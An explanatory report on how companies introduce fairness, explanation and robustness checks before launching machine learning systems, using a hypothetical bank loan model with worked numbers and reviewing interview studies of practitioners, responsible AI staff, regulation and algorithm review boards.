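# How companies that deploy machine learning come to require fairness, explanation and robustness checks before launch

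## What a pre-launch check is and who can stop a launch

A pre-launch check is any test or review that an organisation carries out on a machine learning system before putting it into use. These systems are programs that find patterns in past cases and apply them to new ones. Banks use them to score loan applications, hospitals to flag patients at risk, employers to sort job candidates and insurers to set prices. A fairness check tests whether a system's results differ between demographic groups, and whether the company can reduce or justify the difference. An explanation check tests whether someone can say which inputs drove an output, in terms that suit the person being told. A robustness check tests whether the system still works when its inputs are unusual, shift over time or come from someone trying to fool it.

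A company can run fairness, explanation and robustness checks and launch regardless of the results. A check is a gate if failing it can delay, change or stop the launch, and an advisory review if the product or business side may overrule the result.

### A loan model on its way to launch

A hypothetical American bank wants to decide on small personal loans in seconds. A product manager, the employee responsible for a product's features and launch date, proposes the idea. A data scientist gathers records of past loans, picks inputs such as income, existing debt and length of credit history, and trains a model that turns them into a score. Applicants who score above a cut-off get the loan.

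Banks call the staff who build and use a model the first line, and the separate staff who review its risks the second line. Some second-line staff do model validation, which means they review the design, data, performance and limits of a model they did not help build. Legal and compliance staff who specialise in fair lending law check whether the model discriminates. Some companies, especially large technology firms, also employ responsible AI staff, whose job includes fairness, explanation, safety or similar concerns across the company's AI products. Finally, the executive who runs the lending business signs off on the launch.

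Real lenders work much like this. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators in US consumer finance. Everyone they spoke to at a lender covered by fair lending law described a dedicated fair lending unit. Many said that staff first give each model a risk rating. Models that affect customers more directly get more testing, so a loan-approval model rates near the top. Reviewers then check the inputs for protected characteristics such as race and for proxies, inputs that track a protected characteristic closely enough to stand in for it. A former regulator described green, yellow and red lists of variables, and said no model could use a red one. For the riskiest models, reviewers also compare outcomes between groups.

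The data scientist may not see any of this. At many of these lenders, only the second line holds demographic data, so that nobody can build race into a model. One engineer recalled first-line teams who learned they had to change a model but could not see the analysis that showed why.

The product manager has more influence over the checks than the job title suggests. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. They found that the staff who evaluate fairness or privacy often have to work within timelines and budgets set by model developers or product teams. If the invented bank plans a launch for 1 March and the lawyers first see the model in late February, they will have time to check the approval rates and little else. Many of the studies also describe leaders pushing back when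 such work costs money or would delay a launch.

### The three checks, with numbers

Suppose the second line runs the model on 2,000 past applications, half from group A and half from group B. At the proposed cut-off the bank would approve 600 of the 1,000 applicants in group A and 450 of the 1,000 in group B. The adverse impact ratio is the rate of favourable outcomes in one group divided by the rate in the most favoured group:

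45% ÷ 60% = 0.75

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. To reach a ratio of 0.80, the bank would have to approve 480 people in group B, 30 more than it does now.

Four US federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 for hiring, not lending, as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), kept it in its regulations as a rule of thumb with exceptions in both directions. A large gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. With 20 applicants in each group, 12 approvals against 9 also gives 0.75, and one more approval in the second group raises the ratio to 0.83. A smaller gap may count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. Approval rates of 60% and 51% give 0.85, which passes, but with 1,000 applicants in each group chance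 would hardly ever produce a gap that wide. The ratio also depends on the bank's overall approval rate. Rates of 95% and 80% pass, while 60% and 45% fail, although both pairs are 15 percentage points apart. Lenders interviewed by Black and colleagues used other measures alongside the ratio.

A ratio of 0.75 does not show that the bank has broken the law. Disparate impact is the legal term for a neutral-looking practice that harms a protected group more than others without adequate justification. The bank can argue that the model meets a legitimate business need, or it can look for a less discriminatory alternative, which is a model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap.

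In June 2026, US Justice Department lawyers concluded in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional, because they allow for liability based on disparate effects alone, whatever the employer's likely intent. The guidelines were still in effect then. In July, the National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission in November and an effective date in January 2027. By October, the rescission proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

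The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau decided in April to stop using disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, 2026). The rule took effect on 21 July, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) notes that a pending lawsuit seeks to vacate it. Black and colleagues add that the rule does not settle what the Act prohibits, and that courts have consistently read the Act to cover disparate impact. The bank can keep computing its ratio whatever happens to the rule, but it is less clear who outside the bank will ask to see it.

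For the explanation check, take one refused applicant. Her score is 590, the cut-off is 620 and the average applicant scores 640. Feature attribution is the name for methods that divide a result like hers among the inputs. In the additive kind, which *The Explanation Game* (2019) defines, the shares sum exactly to the difference between her score and a reference value, typically the average. With only two inputs, her account might read:

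590 = 640 − 30 (high debt) − 20 (short credit history)

One widely used method is SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It treats each input as a player and uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. An input's share is the change in the score from adding that input, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added.

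Suppose the expected score is 600 when the bank knows only her debt and 610 when it knows only her credit history. Debt lowers the expected score by 40 points if the bank learns it first (640 to 600) and by 20 if second (610 to 590), for an average of 30. Credit history lowers it by 30 points if first and by 10 if second, for an average of 20.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, once someone has chosen how to score an applicant on partial information, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions, including that the shares add up to the output. The proof leaves that choice open, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses, and the choice affects the result. The bank could fill in a missing input from applicants in general, or only from applicants who resemble this one. If people with short credit histories tend to carry even more debt than she does, the second method might give a score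 of 580 for history alone and 598 for debt alone. The shares would then be 16 points for debt and 34 for history, which changes the main reason for refusing her even though the model is the same.

An explanation also has to suit its audience. The two shares may satisfy a validator without telling the applicant what to do next. Deng and colleagues found many reports of technical staff who lack training in presenting SHAP results to managers, designers or compliance staff. Those may be the people who decide whether the explanation is good enough.

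The robustness check repeats a measurement under worse conditions. On 1,000 loans that the data scientist had set aside from the same years as the training data, the model predicts repayment correctly 860 times. On 1,000 loans from the following year, after interest rates have risen, it is correct 810 times. The validators then move each applicant's stated income up or down by 5%, about the error a careless or optimistic applicant might make, and count how many decisions change. If 80 in 1,000 do, the bank is deciding a fair number of cases on noise. Both accuracy figures exclude applicants the bank rejected, because it learns whether someone repays only if it made the loan.

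A fall from 86% to 81% is a failure only if it exceeds a tolerance that somebody has to choose. One participant interviewed by Black and colleagues said that some lenders let a model degrade by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, and asked why those lenders would not accept a similar loss to narrow a gap between groups.

### Four questions that separate a gate from advice

The invented bank now has its 0.75. Four questions determine what that number does to the launch, and two banks with the same model and the same ratio could answer them like this:

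| Question | Where the check is a gate | Where the check is an advisory review |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the check? | Any model that decides credit must go through it | The product manager asks for it |
| What evidence does it demand? | Approval rates by group, and a ratio of at least 0.80 or a justification that the reviewers accept | Whatever results the team has by the launch meeting |
| Who decides? | The head of fair lending, who does not report to the lending business | The executive who runs the lending business |
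| What follows from failure? | No launch until the team changes the model and repeats the test | A memo goes on file and the launch goes ahead |

In practice, companies mix the two columns. The lenders that Black and colleagues studied have a firm trigger. They always had a testing procedure, and almost all staff believed that regulators expected one. Their evidence is looser because firms choose their own measures and thresholds, and some participants wished a regulator would set a number. The business makes the decision. One engineer called fair lending "a legal advisor" and said that company policy lets an executive decide a less discriminatory model is not worth its cost, launch the original and accept the legal risk. So a company can require a check without being bound by the result.

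Such advice has some value, because an executive who overrules the lawyers takes on a risk they have spelled out, and some executives will not want it. But the outcome then depends on that executive's appetite for risk rather than on the ratio. At the invented bank, the validators can withhold their approval and the lawyers can object, but either group can stop the launch only if the people who want it cannot bypass them.

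Outside rules can strengthen or weaken a check's power to stop a launch. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance from 2011. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued the same guidance to the banks it oversees, and its *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the approach as risk-based. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the third agency involved, said that the guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards" and that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, as quoted in Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). A bank may still require model validation before launch, but it will have to rely more on its own policy to enforce that requirement.

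### Why outsiders see so little

Outsiders can't easily learn how often companies treat a check as a gate that can stop a launch. They can't inspect a product that was never launched, and a gate with no recorded refusals may be a formality, or may be so well known that teams fix their models before they reach it. Companies keep their reviews confidential, and so do lending regulators. Black and colleagues describe supervision as secret by design, which lets lenders speak candidly to examiners but can keep researchers and policymakers from learning what happens. Researchers therefore mostly have to ask people. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, three used contextual inquiry, in which the researcher observes people at work, and two ran controlled experiments. The people who agree to talk are not a random sample. Black and colleagues approached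 more than 100 practitioners to recruit 35, and they warn that legal sensitivities and the wish to give a good impression may have shaped the answers. Participants can also describe company policy sincerely but be wrong about what happens just before a launch.

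## Interviews with product teams on fairness and explanation checks

Deng and colleagues started with 45 papers they already knew and built a collection of 161 studies. They searched four computer science databases for words such as "fairness" and "harm" combined with words such as "interview" and "survey". They also looked at the first 300 results of each search in broader databases such as PubMed, and followed citations until they found no new studies. They kept only peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in industry, and stopped collecting in August 2025. Most of the studies deal with models that predict or classify, like the bank's loan model, rather than systems that generate text or images.

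The 106 interview studies had 27 participants on average. Workshops were used in 26 studies, 18 of which also included interviews. All nine reviewers had written studies of the kind they were collecting, including several discussed below, so they were partly summarising their own work. Their review is a good guide to what practitioners report and how the reports have changed, but it can't show how many companies run a check, because almost none of the studies used a random sample.

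### Fairness checks from 2019 to 2022

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of fairness work in commercial product teams. The researchers interviewed 35 people from 25 teams at ten major companies. The teams' products included chatbots, web search and automated essay scoring. The researchers then surveyed 267 practitioners.

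The interviewees mostly described fairness testing as a response to complaints. A software engineer in image classification said that you release the model and learn about fairness problems "if someone raises hell online". The same teams looked for security risks before anyone complained. So these companies knew how to check a product in advance, but had not set up a way to do so for fairness.

The survey results were similar. About half the respondents (51%) said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often found serious problems only after deployment, and 36% said their team did not prioritise fairness at all. Only 26% of respondents were asked about fairness metrics, and 23% of those (about 16 of 69 people) said it was very or extremely accurate that their team had them. Without a metric or some other standard, a team cannot determine whether a product has failed a fairness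 check before launch.

Some teams wanted to compare results between demographic groups but didn't know who belonged to which group. Companies that sell software to American schools typically can't collect that information about individual pupils, because of privacy law or district policy. One team in automated hiring built a tool, the "SETHtimator", that guessed sex and ethnicity from names and internet addresses. The team decided not to use the tool, which one of its data scientists called buggy. Other interviewees worried that guesses like these would introduce new biases, and that the tools making them would also need to be audited.

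In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021) asked 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies to plan a fairness check as well as talk about one. The researchers interviewed a product manager from each team, then ran two 90-minute workshops in which the team chose a performance measure, the groups most likely to get worse results, and the data needed to compare them. Seven of the ten teams finished. The workshops were two to six weeks apart, and the researchers encouraged the teams to keep planning in between, but none of them discussed the plan again until the researchers came back. This is a small observation, but it is direct evidence of what teams did, and most of the evidence in this field comes from people describing their own work.

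One team was building a system to detect fraudulent money transfers. The fraud detection staff wanted a strict model and the business side wanted a lenient one, and a team member said the dispute came close to "a literal fight". The team got the two sides to agree on how to measure overall performance and, in the member's words, "gave in to the commercial point of view". It then found that it could not choose a fairness measure without going back to the same parties. The team's technical manager said the customers, which were the companies that ran the transfer platforms, should define the best metric. Nobody consulted the people whose honest transfers the system might flag, although a fairness check would have been mainly for their benefit.

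Other teams in the workshops had no demographic data and considered asking their own colleagues for some. An applied scientist pointed out that this would cover only "people who type like us, talk like us". Managers wanted to expand the products quickly to more countries and languages, and many teams felt pressure to deploy first and assess fairness later.

Legal risk did not always produce a working check either. Deng and colleagues describe a few early studies in regulated fields, including hiring and health care, in which organisations formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned it to anyone with the skills to do it. The lenders that Black and colleagues interviewed had dedicated units for this testing, and examiners reviewed the results.

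### Fairness checks since 2023

Deng and colleagues' review found that, in studies published after 2023, many practitioners described established in-house procedures for fairness testing. Companies had created specialist jobs, and some teams now looked for bias in the training data while they were still deciding what to build. The reviewers see a clear shift from improvised work to routine, but two of the studies they cite for it support a more modest conclusion.

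Smith, Burke and Fiesler interviewed 21 experts, 11 in industry and 10 in universities, about how companies evaluate fairness for *Pragmatic Fairness* (2025). The interviews focused on recommender systems, which choose the songs, posts or products that a person sees. Smith's doctoral dissertation, *Measuring the Immeasurable* (2025), gives a fuller account.

The people in industry did have procedures. One had helped draw up a standard list of 12 to 15 identity characteristics to test for, but there was only enough time and money to test some of them. Another team had no access to users abroad, so it set up test accounts, such as one for an imaginary nurse in Bangladesh, and looked at what the model recommended. Where demographic data was missing, some used measures such as the Gini coefficient, which describes how unequally something, such as plays on a music service, is distributed across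 a population. It is 0 if every musician gets the same number of plays and nearly 1 if one musician gets them all. Because the coefficient doesn't use demographic data, it can't detect a gap between demographic groups. For example, it would be the same whether all or half of the popular musicians were men.

Three of the experts said that they set a limit on how much business performance could fall, then made the model as fair as they could within it, with no pass mark for fairness. Suppose a social network will accept a loss of at most 0.5% in the time people spend on its feed. A change that halves the gap between groups goes ahead if it reduces that time by 0.4%, but not if it reduces it by 0.6%. Of the two measures, only business performance can stop a launch, however unfair the model is. A company could truthfully call this a fairness evaluation before launch, even though the review is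 only advisory.

The evaluators also depended on the teams that owned the models. One evaluator said a team might have no time that quarter and ask them to come back in three to six months. Two experts relied partly on social media posts to find out what to test for, much as Holstein's interviewees had seven years earlier.

The other study, *From Expectation to Habit* (Voria, Lambiase and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 181 people with programming experience about why they used fairness toolkits, which are software packages for measuring and reducing gaps between groups. It tested a general theory of why people adopt technology by estimating which of several possible influences, including habit, ease of use, colleagues' opinions and support at work, were associated with intending to use a toolkit and actually using one. Habit and an expectation that the toolkit would work well had the strongest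 associations. Organisational support had no significant effect on the intention to adopt a toolkit. Deng and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that fairness testing has become habitual for some developers, especially where their organisations support it. The survey shows that people who report a habit of using toolkits also tend to report using them, but not how many people have the habit or whether that number has grown. The researchers also gave priority to recruits who already knew the toolkits well.

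### How teams use fairness toolkits

The most frequently mentioned toolkits are Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360, both free. They measure fairness and offer methods for reducing gaps between groups by adjusting the training data, the learning process or the model's outputs. Few practitioners in these studies had used one before 2022. Deng and colleagues report that since 2023 many have described using the toolkits to audit products and praised them for saving teams from writing every test from scratch.

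But a team using a toolkit still has to decide which measure matters. The invented bank's model would approve 600 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 450 of 1,000 in group B. Suppose the bank could know that 700 applicants in group A and 525 in group B would repay a loan, and that the model approves 560 and 420 of those who would repay.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
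| Share of all applicants approved | 60% | 45% | Group B does worse (ratio of 0.75) |
| Share approved among those who would repay | 80% | 80% | No gap |
| Share who would repay among those approved | 93% | 93% | No gap |
| Share of all decisions that are correct | 82% | 86.5% | The model works better for group B |

All four rows describe the same model, and none is a mistake, since each measures something different. The second, which specialists call equal opportunity, has serious defenders. But a team that calculates all four before deciding which to present can nearly always find a reassuring one. *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) documents this practice. According to Deng and colleagues' summary of the study, many practitioners ran every metric in the toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, and used the ones they picked to justify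 the model. The obvious safeguard is to have someone other than the model's builders choose the measure before seeing the results.

Practitioners also misuse the methods for reducing a gap between groups. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try to) Use Fairness Toolkits*, had practitioners think aloud as they worked. Some tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the data. That fails if other inputs act as proxies for sex, and nobody can measure the gap afterwards unless the team keeps a separate record of each person's sex. Second-line reviewers at many lenders keep such a record.

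Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise popular toolkits for building in the four-fifths rule without its legal nuances. A developer who sees a ratio above 0.80 may wrongly take it as legal clearance.

Better explanations of each metric would solve only part of the problem. Smith also interviewed 15 practitioners at Spotify, using a decision tree that led from a team's situation to a set of suitable metrics. Many said they would struggle to choose between the approaches, largely because they all seemed equally important. A toolkit can't determine whose disadvantage counts most, so someone with authority has to decide.

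### Explanation checks

Explanation work was just as improvised at first. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners who had experience explaining models. According to Deng and colleagues, these practitioners often had to invent their own methods because their companies offered no process or resources for this work.

Recent interviewees more often describe rules. Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2025), in *How Do ML Practitioners Perceive Explainability?*, found that practitioners in Germany had to meet formal requirements that came from regulation, demands from clients and the business, corporate risk management, and internal ethics policies. These requirements probably differ a good deal in force. A client can refuse to buy a model that nobody can explain, and a regulator may be able to impose a penalty, but an ethics policy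 stops a launch only if someone inside the company is willing and able to enforce it.

Clients seem to have a lot of influence over which checks get support. Deng and colleagues cite two other recent studies in which explanation work gained support inside companies once teams could show that customers wanted it. The fraud detection team, however, had set fairness aside because of its customer's preferences. The difference may arise because customers can tell at once whether a product explains its decisions, but can't see a gap between groups unless someone measures it. If so, commercial pressure will lead to explanation checks more readily than fairness checks, which will need another source of support.

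Teams have also begun to adapt their explanations to the audience. Many start with SHAP or LIME (which explains a single decision by fitting a simple model to the cases around it) and then show only the inputs that matter most to the reader. This can make an explanation more useful but less complete. The invented bank's refused applicant lost 30 points for high debt and 20 for a short credit history. A screen meant to show what she can change might list only the debt. That could be the right advice for her, but a validator who saw the same screen would miss 20 of the 50 points. A rule requiring an explanation for every decision doesn't specify which version the check should examine.

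A formal requirement also does not ensure that people understand the result. Deng and colleagues found reports of practitioners misreading or over-trusting explanations both before and after 2023, and researchers have also studied this problem in experiments. In some companies, user experience researchers, who study how people use a product, now help coordinate the checks between engineers and other staff. This may catch explanations that only engineers can follow.

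### Changed practice or different interviewees

The early studies mostly recruited members of product teams, but later ones often recruited specialists. Smith's participants described themselves as experts in fairness or recommender systems. For *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job* (2024), Madaio, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners who had all done some responsible AI work and 24 people who had developed training in it. Even in this select group, most participants were largely self-taught, and one had relied mainly on following the right people on Twitter. People whose job is to test for fairness will naturally report that their company does so, even if other teams there have never heard of them.

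But the early interviewees weren't typical either. Holstein and colleagues deliberately approached teams whose products had attracted bad press over bias, and they warned that their participants might be unusually motivated. Even so, these participants lacked metrics, time and support. Later researchers were able to interview specialists in jobs that were rare in 2018. Companies made a real change by creating those jobs, whatever the specialists are able to achieve in them.

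According to Deng and colleagues, Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue. Because both rounds involved the same people, a change of sample can't explain the shift. But a company can take fairness more seriously without testing for it, so the finding doesn't show that testing increased.

*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) draws on interviews with 26 practitioners with varied backgrounds in 23 countries. The researchers concluded that teams still need agreed definitions and metrics for fairness, as well as formal processes. Holstein's interviewees had asked for much the same in 2018, and one wanted a fairness checklist like the one developers already used for accuracy. With barely more than one person per country, the study can't show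 how common these gaps are anywhere, but it is some evidence against the idea that fairness testing has become routine.

The review by Deng and colleagues contains evidence against steady progress. In more than 120 of the 161 studies, from the earliest to the most recent, they found that companies often gave this kind of work a lower priority than building and releasing products. More than 120 found that even the people responsible for it often lacked training or expertise. The most likely interpretation is that large companies now have more specialists and written procedures than in 2018, that many product teams still work without them, and that procedures give the people who run them little power over a launch. Other studies have asked specialists directly how they gain such power.

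Interviews have weaknesses that careful recruitment can't remove. Smith notes that participants may give answers they think are socially acceptable, and may sincerely value something they don't prioritize in practice. Many people whom Holstein and colleagues contacted declined, often because they feared bad press or the loss of trade secrets, so the companies with the most to hide are probably missing from the interviews. Those who agreed could review their quotations before publication.

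These pressures mostly encourage practitioners to make their testing sound better than it is, so admissions of weakness deserve more trust than descriptions of a well-run process. A practitioner gains little by admitting to giving in to the commercial side or to having no pass mark. A few such admissions are enough to show that a check can lack the power to stop a launch, but not how often that happens.

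### Start-ups and small firms

Deng and colleagues report that start-ups find it harder than large technology companies do to support this work. Crockett and co-authors found in 2021 that people in small businesses and start-ups saw the point of testing for bias and explaining their models, but had little time for either while trying to keep their companies in business.

A company's size affects the design of a check as well as its budget. The invented bank has validators who didn't build the model and lawyers who don't report to the lending business. In a company of ten people, the engineer who trained the model may be the only one able to review it, and may own shares whose value depends on the next sale. There may also be no clear launch date. Vakkuri and co-authors titled their 2020 study of start-up-like settings *"This Is Just a Prototype"*. A team that still considers its product a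 prototype never reaches the point where a pre-launch check is due, even if customers are already using the product.

National institutions can make up for some of this. Sloane and Zakrzewski, who studied German AI start-ups in 2022, found that Germany's tradition of works councils, which give employees a say in how a company is run, had helped establish ethical frameworks. But at least five of the six studies on start-ups that Deng and colleagues cite date from 2020 to 2022, so their evidence of progress since 2023 comes mainly from larger companies. They leave open how a start-up could maintain clear responsibility for such checks.

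Many small firms buy models rather than build them, which splits up the information that a fairness check needs. Cobbe and co-authors (2023) describe supply chains in which each company can see only a little way beyond its own part. A small employer that buys a tool to rank job applicants can compare selection rates across demographic groups, but with so few applicants, a single decision can change the ratio between them substantially. The vendor could get a reliable figure by pooling results from hundreds of employers, but only if those employers collect demographic data and agree to share it.

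## Interviews with responsible AI staff on gaining a say over launches

Responsible AI staff can rarely stop a launch themselves, so they have to persuade someone who can. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people in 19 organisations about how this worked. The interviews took place in late 2019, mostly with people in the United States. Eleven of the 26 volunteered for responsible AI work outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone.

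The researchers sorted the answers into common practices, emerging practices and hopes. Most organisations acted only under outside pressure, especially from the press, and often nobody knew who was responsible for the work. A few had begun to review systems before release, set up internal review boards or give staff a way to raise concerns with management. In 2019, most interviewees could still only hope that every new feature would one day need a responsible AI review before release.

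In several cases, a company set up a paid team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to launch. Some of those volunteers put their careers at risk. One data scientist had seen ethical problems but said that more senior people made the decisions and didn't welcome scrutiny.

Rakova and colleagues also took their early results to a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed what would help. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from ordinary employees to outside board members, to have a veto that nobody could overrule. Such a veto would be a full gate on launches, but individual staff in the later studies had no comparable power.

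### Persuasion and personal risk

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible AI staff at technology and consulting firms. They call these staff "ethics entrepreneurs", adapting sociologists' term for people who build new practices inside an existing organisation.

Colleagues were mostly friendly to the ethics entrepreneurs until their advice threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled the time and money, and many product teams asked for advice only after training the model, when any large change meant a delay. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would defend the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch. Frequent reorganisations made it harder to gain influence, because staff who relied on personal relationships had to build new ones. One doctoral student had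 three bosses during a three-month internship.

The staff who pushed hardest for changes took the most risk. One man, whom the researchers call Dave, left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected to be the one telling teams to pull a product just before launch, without the seniority to make that decision or any protection if he did. Many participants said that colleagues from marginalised backgrounds felt this pressure more. Objecting is safer for a bank's validator, whose job includes withholding approval, than for someone without formal power, who can look like a troublemaker for raising the same objection.

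Ali and colleagues also spoke to a director at a large technology company who worked outside responsible AI. He said he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team because each team had its own standards and the company already reviewed launches. His account suggests that the launch review was not connected to the fairness team. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

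The researchers contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements. Former employees with grievances may have been freer to talk than contented current ones. That makes the director's account useful, because he had no grievance and still described a fairness team that had no part in his launches.

### Making a check easy to accept

Staff who lack the power to require a new check can attach it to one that teams already have to pass. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, held interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies, including engineers, designers and product managers. One data scientist had written checklists to help product teams spot racial bias, and the company had rejected them several times. But every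 product team already had to answer ten questions about privacy before a launch. The data scientist won over the privacy team, and together they added questions about fairness to the same form.

This arrangement made sure the fairness questions were asked, with almost no extra work. It did less to turn them into a check that could block a launch. A team had to answer the questions, but the data scientist didn't describe anyone with the power to reject a bad answer. The data scientist also doubted that the arrangement would last and wanted a separate fairness procedure. Fairness and privacy can conflict too, because fairness checks often need demographic data.

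A product manager in the same study scored products from 1 to 10 and gave low scores to those with no fairness analysis or explanation, because engineers "just don't like low scores". The tactic relies on engineers' pride instead of authority. Other participants used numbers in the same way but worried that the numbers left out much of what fairness means. A team that wants a better score may also do whatever raises it with the least effort.

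Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, interviewed 16 people at 13 companies in mid-2023 about what had led their employers to invest in responsible AI. Many said that the easiest measures were the most likely to succeed. Someone at a social media company described "time-boxes", in which a product team agrees to delay a launch by a fixed number of weeks and to show effort on responsible AI during that time. The team accepts because it knows when the delay will end. But the team only has to show effort, so it can launch the product without fixing the problem. A participant at a large manufacturer said "We try not to be a gate", believing that product teams would otherwise ignore them.

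Many of the ethics entrepreneurs wanted to join projects earlier, when changes are easy to make, but that is hard in a large company. A participant at a big financial firm told Wang and colleagues that thousands of teams were working on thousands of models, and that about 80% of the models were trials that never launched. If specialists spent a day on each of 1,000 new models, about 800 of those days would go to models that nobody used. Specialists could avoid this waste by waiting until a launch is likely, but by then the team thinks it has finished. A risk rating like the one many lenders use would help specialists choose which models to review, although it can't predict which trials will launch.

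### Current and expected law

Nearly all of the participants in Wang and colleagues' study named legal compliance as a reason to invest in responsible AI, and one mentioned fines in the billions. An employee who can cite a law no longer has to win an argument about values. But five participants described legal rules, real or imagined, that had hindered their work. One participant's company collected pronouns instead of gender to get round limits on demographic data. Another said companies worry that responsible AI work may itself create legal risk. For example, if a bank calculates a ratio of 0.75, an opponent's lawyers may ask to see the record.

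Laws that haven't taken effect can help too. The participant from the big financial firm said the firm already followed stricter rules than the law required, in case the law changed. Another participant saw voluntary checks as a way to persuade regulators that they didn't need to impose harsher ones. But a third pointed out that by moving early, a company may build something that conflicts with the eventual rule.

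The European Union's AI Act is now the largest test of this lever. Its high-risk category includes CV-sorting software and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law. The duties for these uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. In June, the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone some of the Act's obligations, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council, which represents national governments, gave its final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline by its research service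 updated in October 2026.

The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The law will presume that a high-risk system complies if it meets the official European standards. The bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. An employee who wants a fairness check on a hiring tool can cite the law's deadline but can't yet say which test will satisfy the law.

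The Act's deadline is also a less persuasive argument than it was. Anyone who said in 2025 that the company had to be ready by August 2026 was wrong, and colleagues may remember the mistake. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give Brussels more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and as long as critics press that case, a product manager has some reason to wait. But lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties rather than repealing them, so a company planning a hiring tool for 2028 still has a deadline to meet.

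### Bad press, customers and future costs

Fear of bad press was the only motive that every participant in Wang and colleagues' study mentioned. Six found it useful to have a list of other companies' public failures ready for meetings. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees asked co-workers what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Asking this requires no law or metric, and a manager can understand it immediately.

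Fear of the press can also discourage responsible AI work. The participant at the social media company said the company avoided any such effort that outsiders could see, because journalists might criticise it as inadequate. This fear is strongest for failures that make a good story, such as an offensive chatbot reply that anyone can screenshot, and weaker for those that stay hidden until someone measures them, such as a gap in a bank's approval rates.

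Customers can press a company in private, and 13 of the 16 participants mentioned their influence. One worked at a small firm in the hiring industry whose customers included small companies that couldn't risk using a biased system, so the firm would make no profit without their trust. A participant at a bank said that people would trust the bank less if it damaged its brand. But customer demand can work against fairness when the buyer loses nothing from an unfair product, as with the fraud detection system in the previous section. Buyers may also struggle to tell a careful supplier from one that only claims to be careful. One participant said that companies were competing to look responsible, but that nobody could call their efforts inadequate because nobody agreed on what was enough.

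Staff also argue that checks save money because problems cost less to fix before launch than after. This is often true, but it's hard to prove in a single case. Ali and colleagues interviewed a former intern at a company that made money from user engagement. His job was to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its AI products alone than by adding friction to make them safer. He never saw strong enough evidence while he was there. People who wanted to launch had engagement figures, while those who wanted to slow down had to predict the cost of a harm that hadn't happened. Ten participants in Wang and colleagues' study said that responsible AI came second to a product's usefulness and financial success.

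### Algorithm review boards

Some organisations give the decision to a committee. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 practitioners in 2023 for *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, and eight described such a board where they worked.

| Board | Members | What it reviews | Can it refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Privacy officers, researchers, and people from industry and non-profits | Depends on risk | No |
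| Technology | At least one technical and one sociotechnical specialist | Documentation | No |
| Health, first | One-third from leadership, such as managers and lead data scientists | Everything | Yes, by majority vote |
| Health, second | Specialists in ethics, privacy, security, law, operations and clinical care | Documentation | Yes, by unanimous vote |
| Health, third | At least a regulatory expert, a biostatistician and an operational leader | Everything | Yes, the co-chairs decide |
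| Health, fourth | Clinicians | What developers ask it to review | No |
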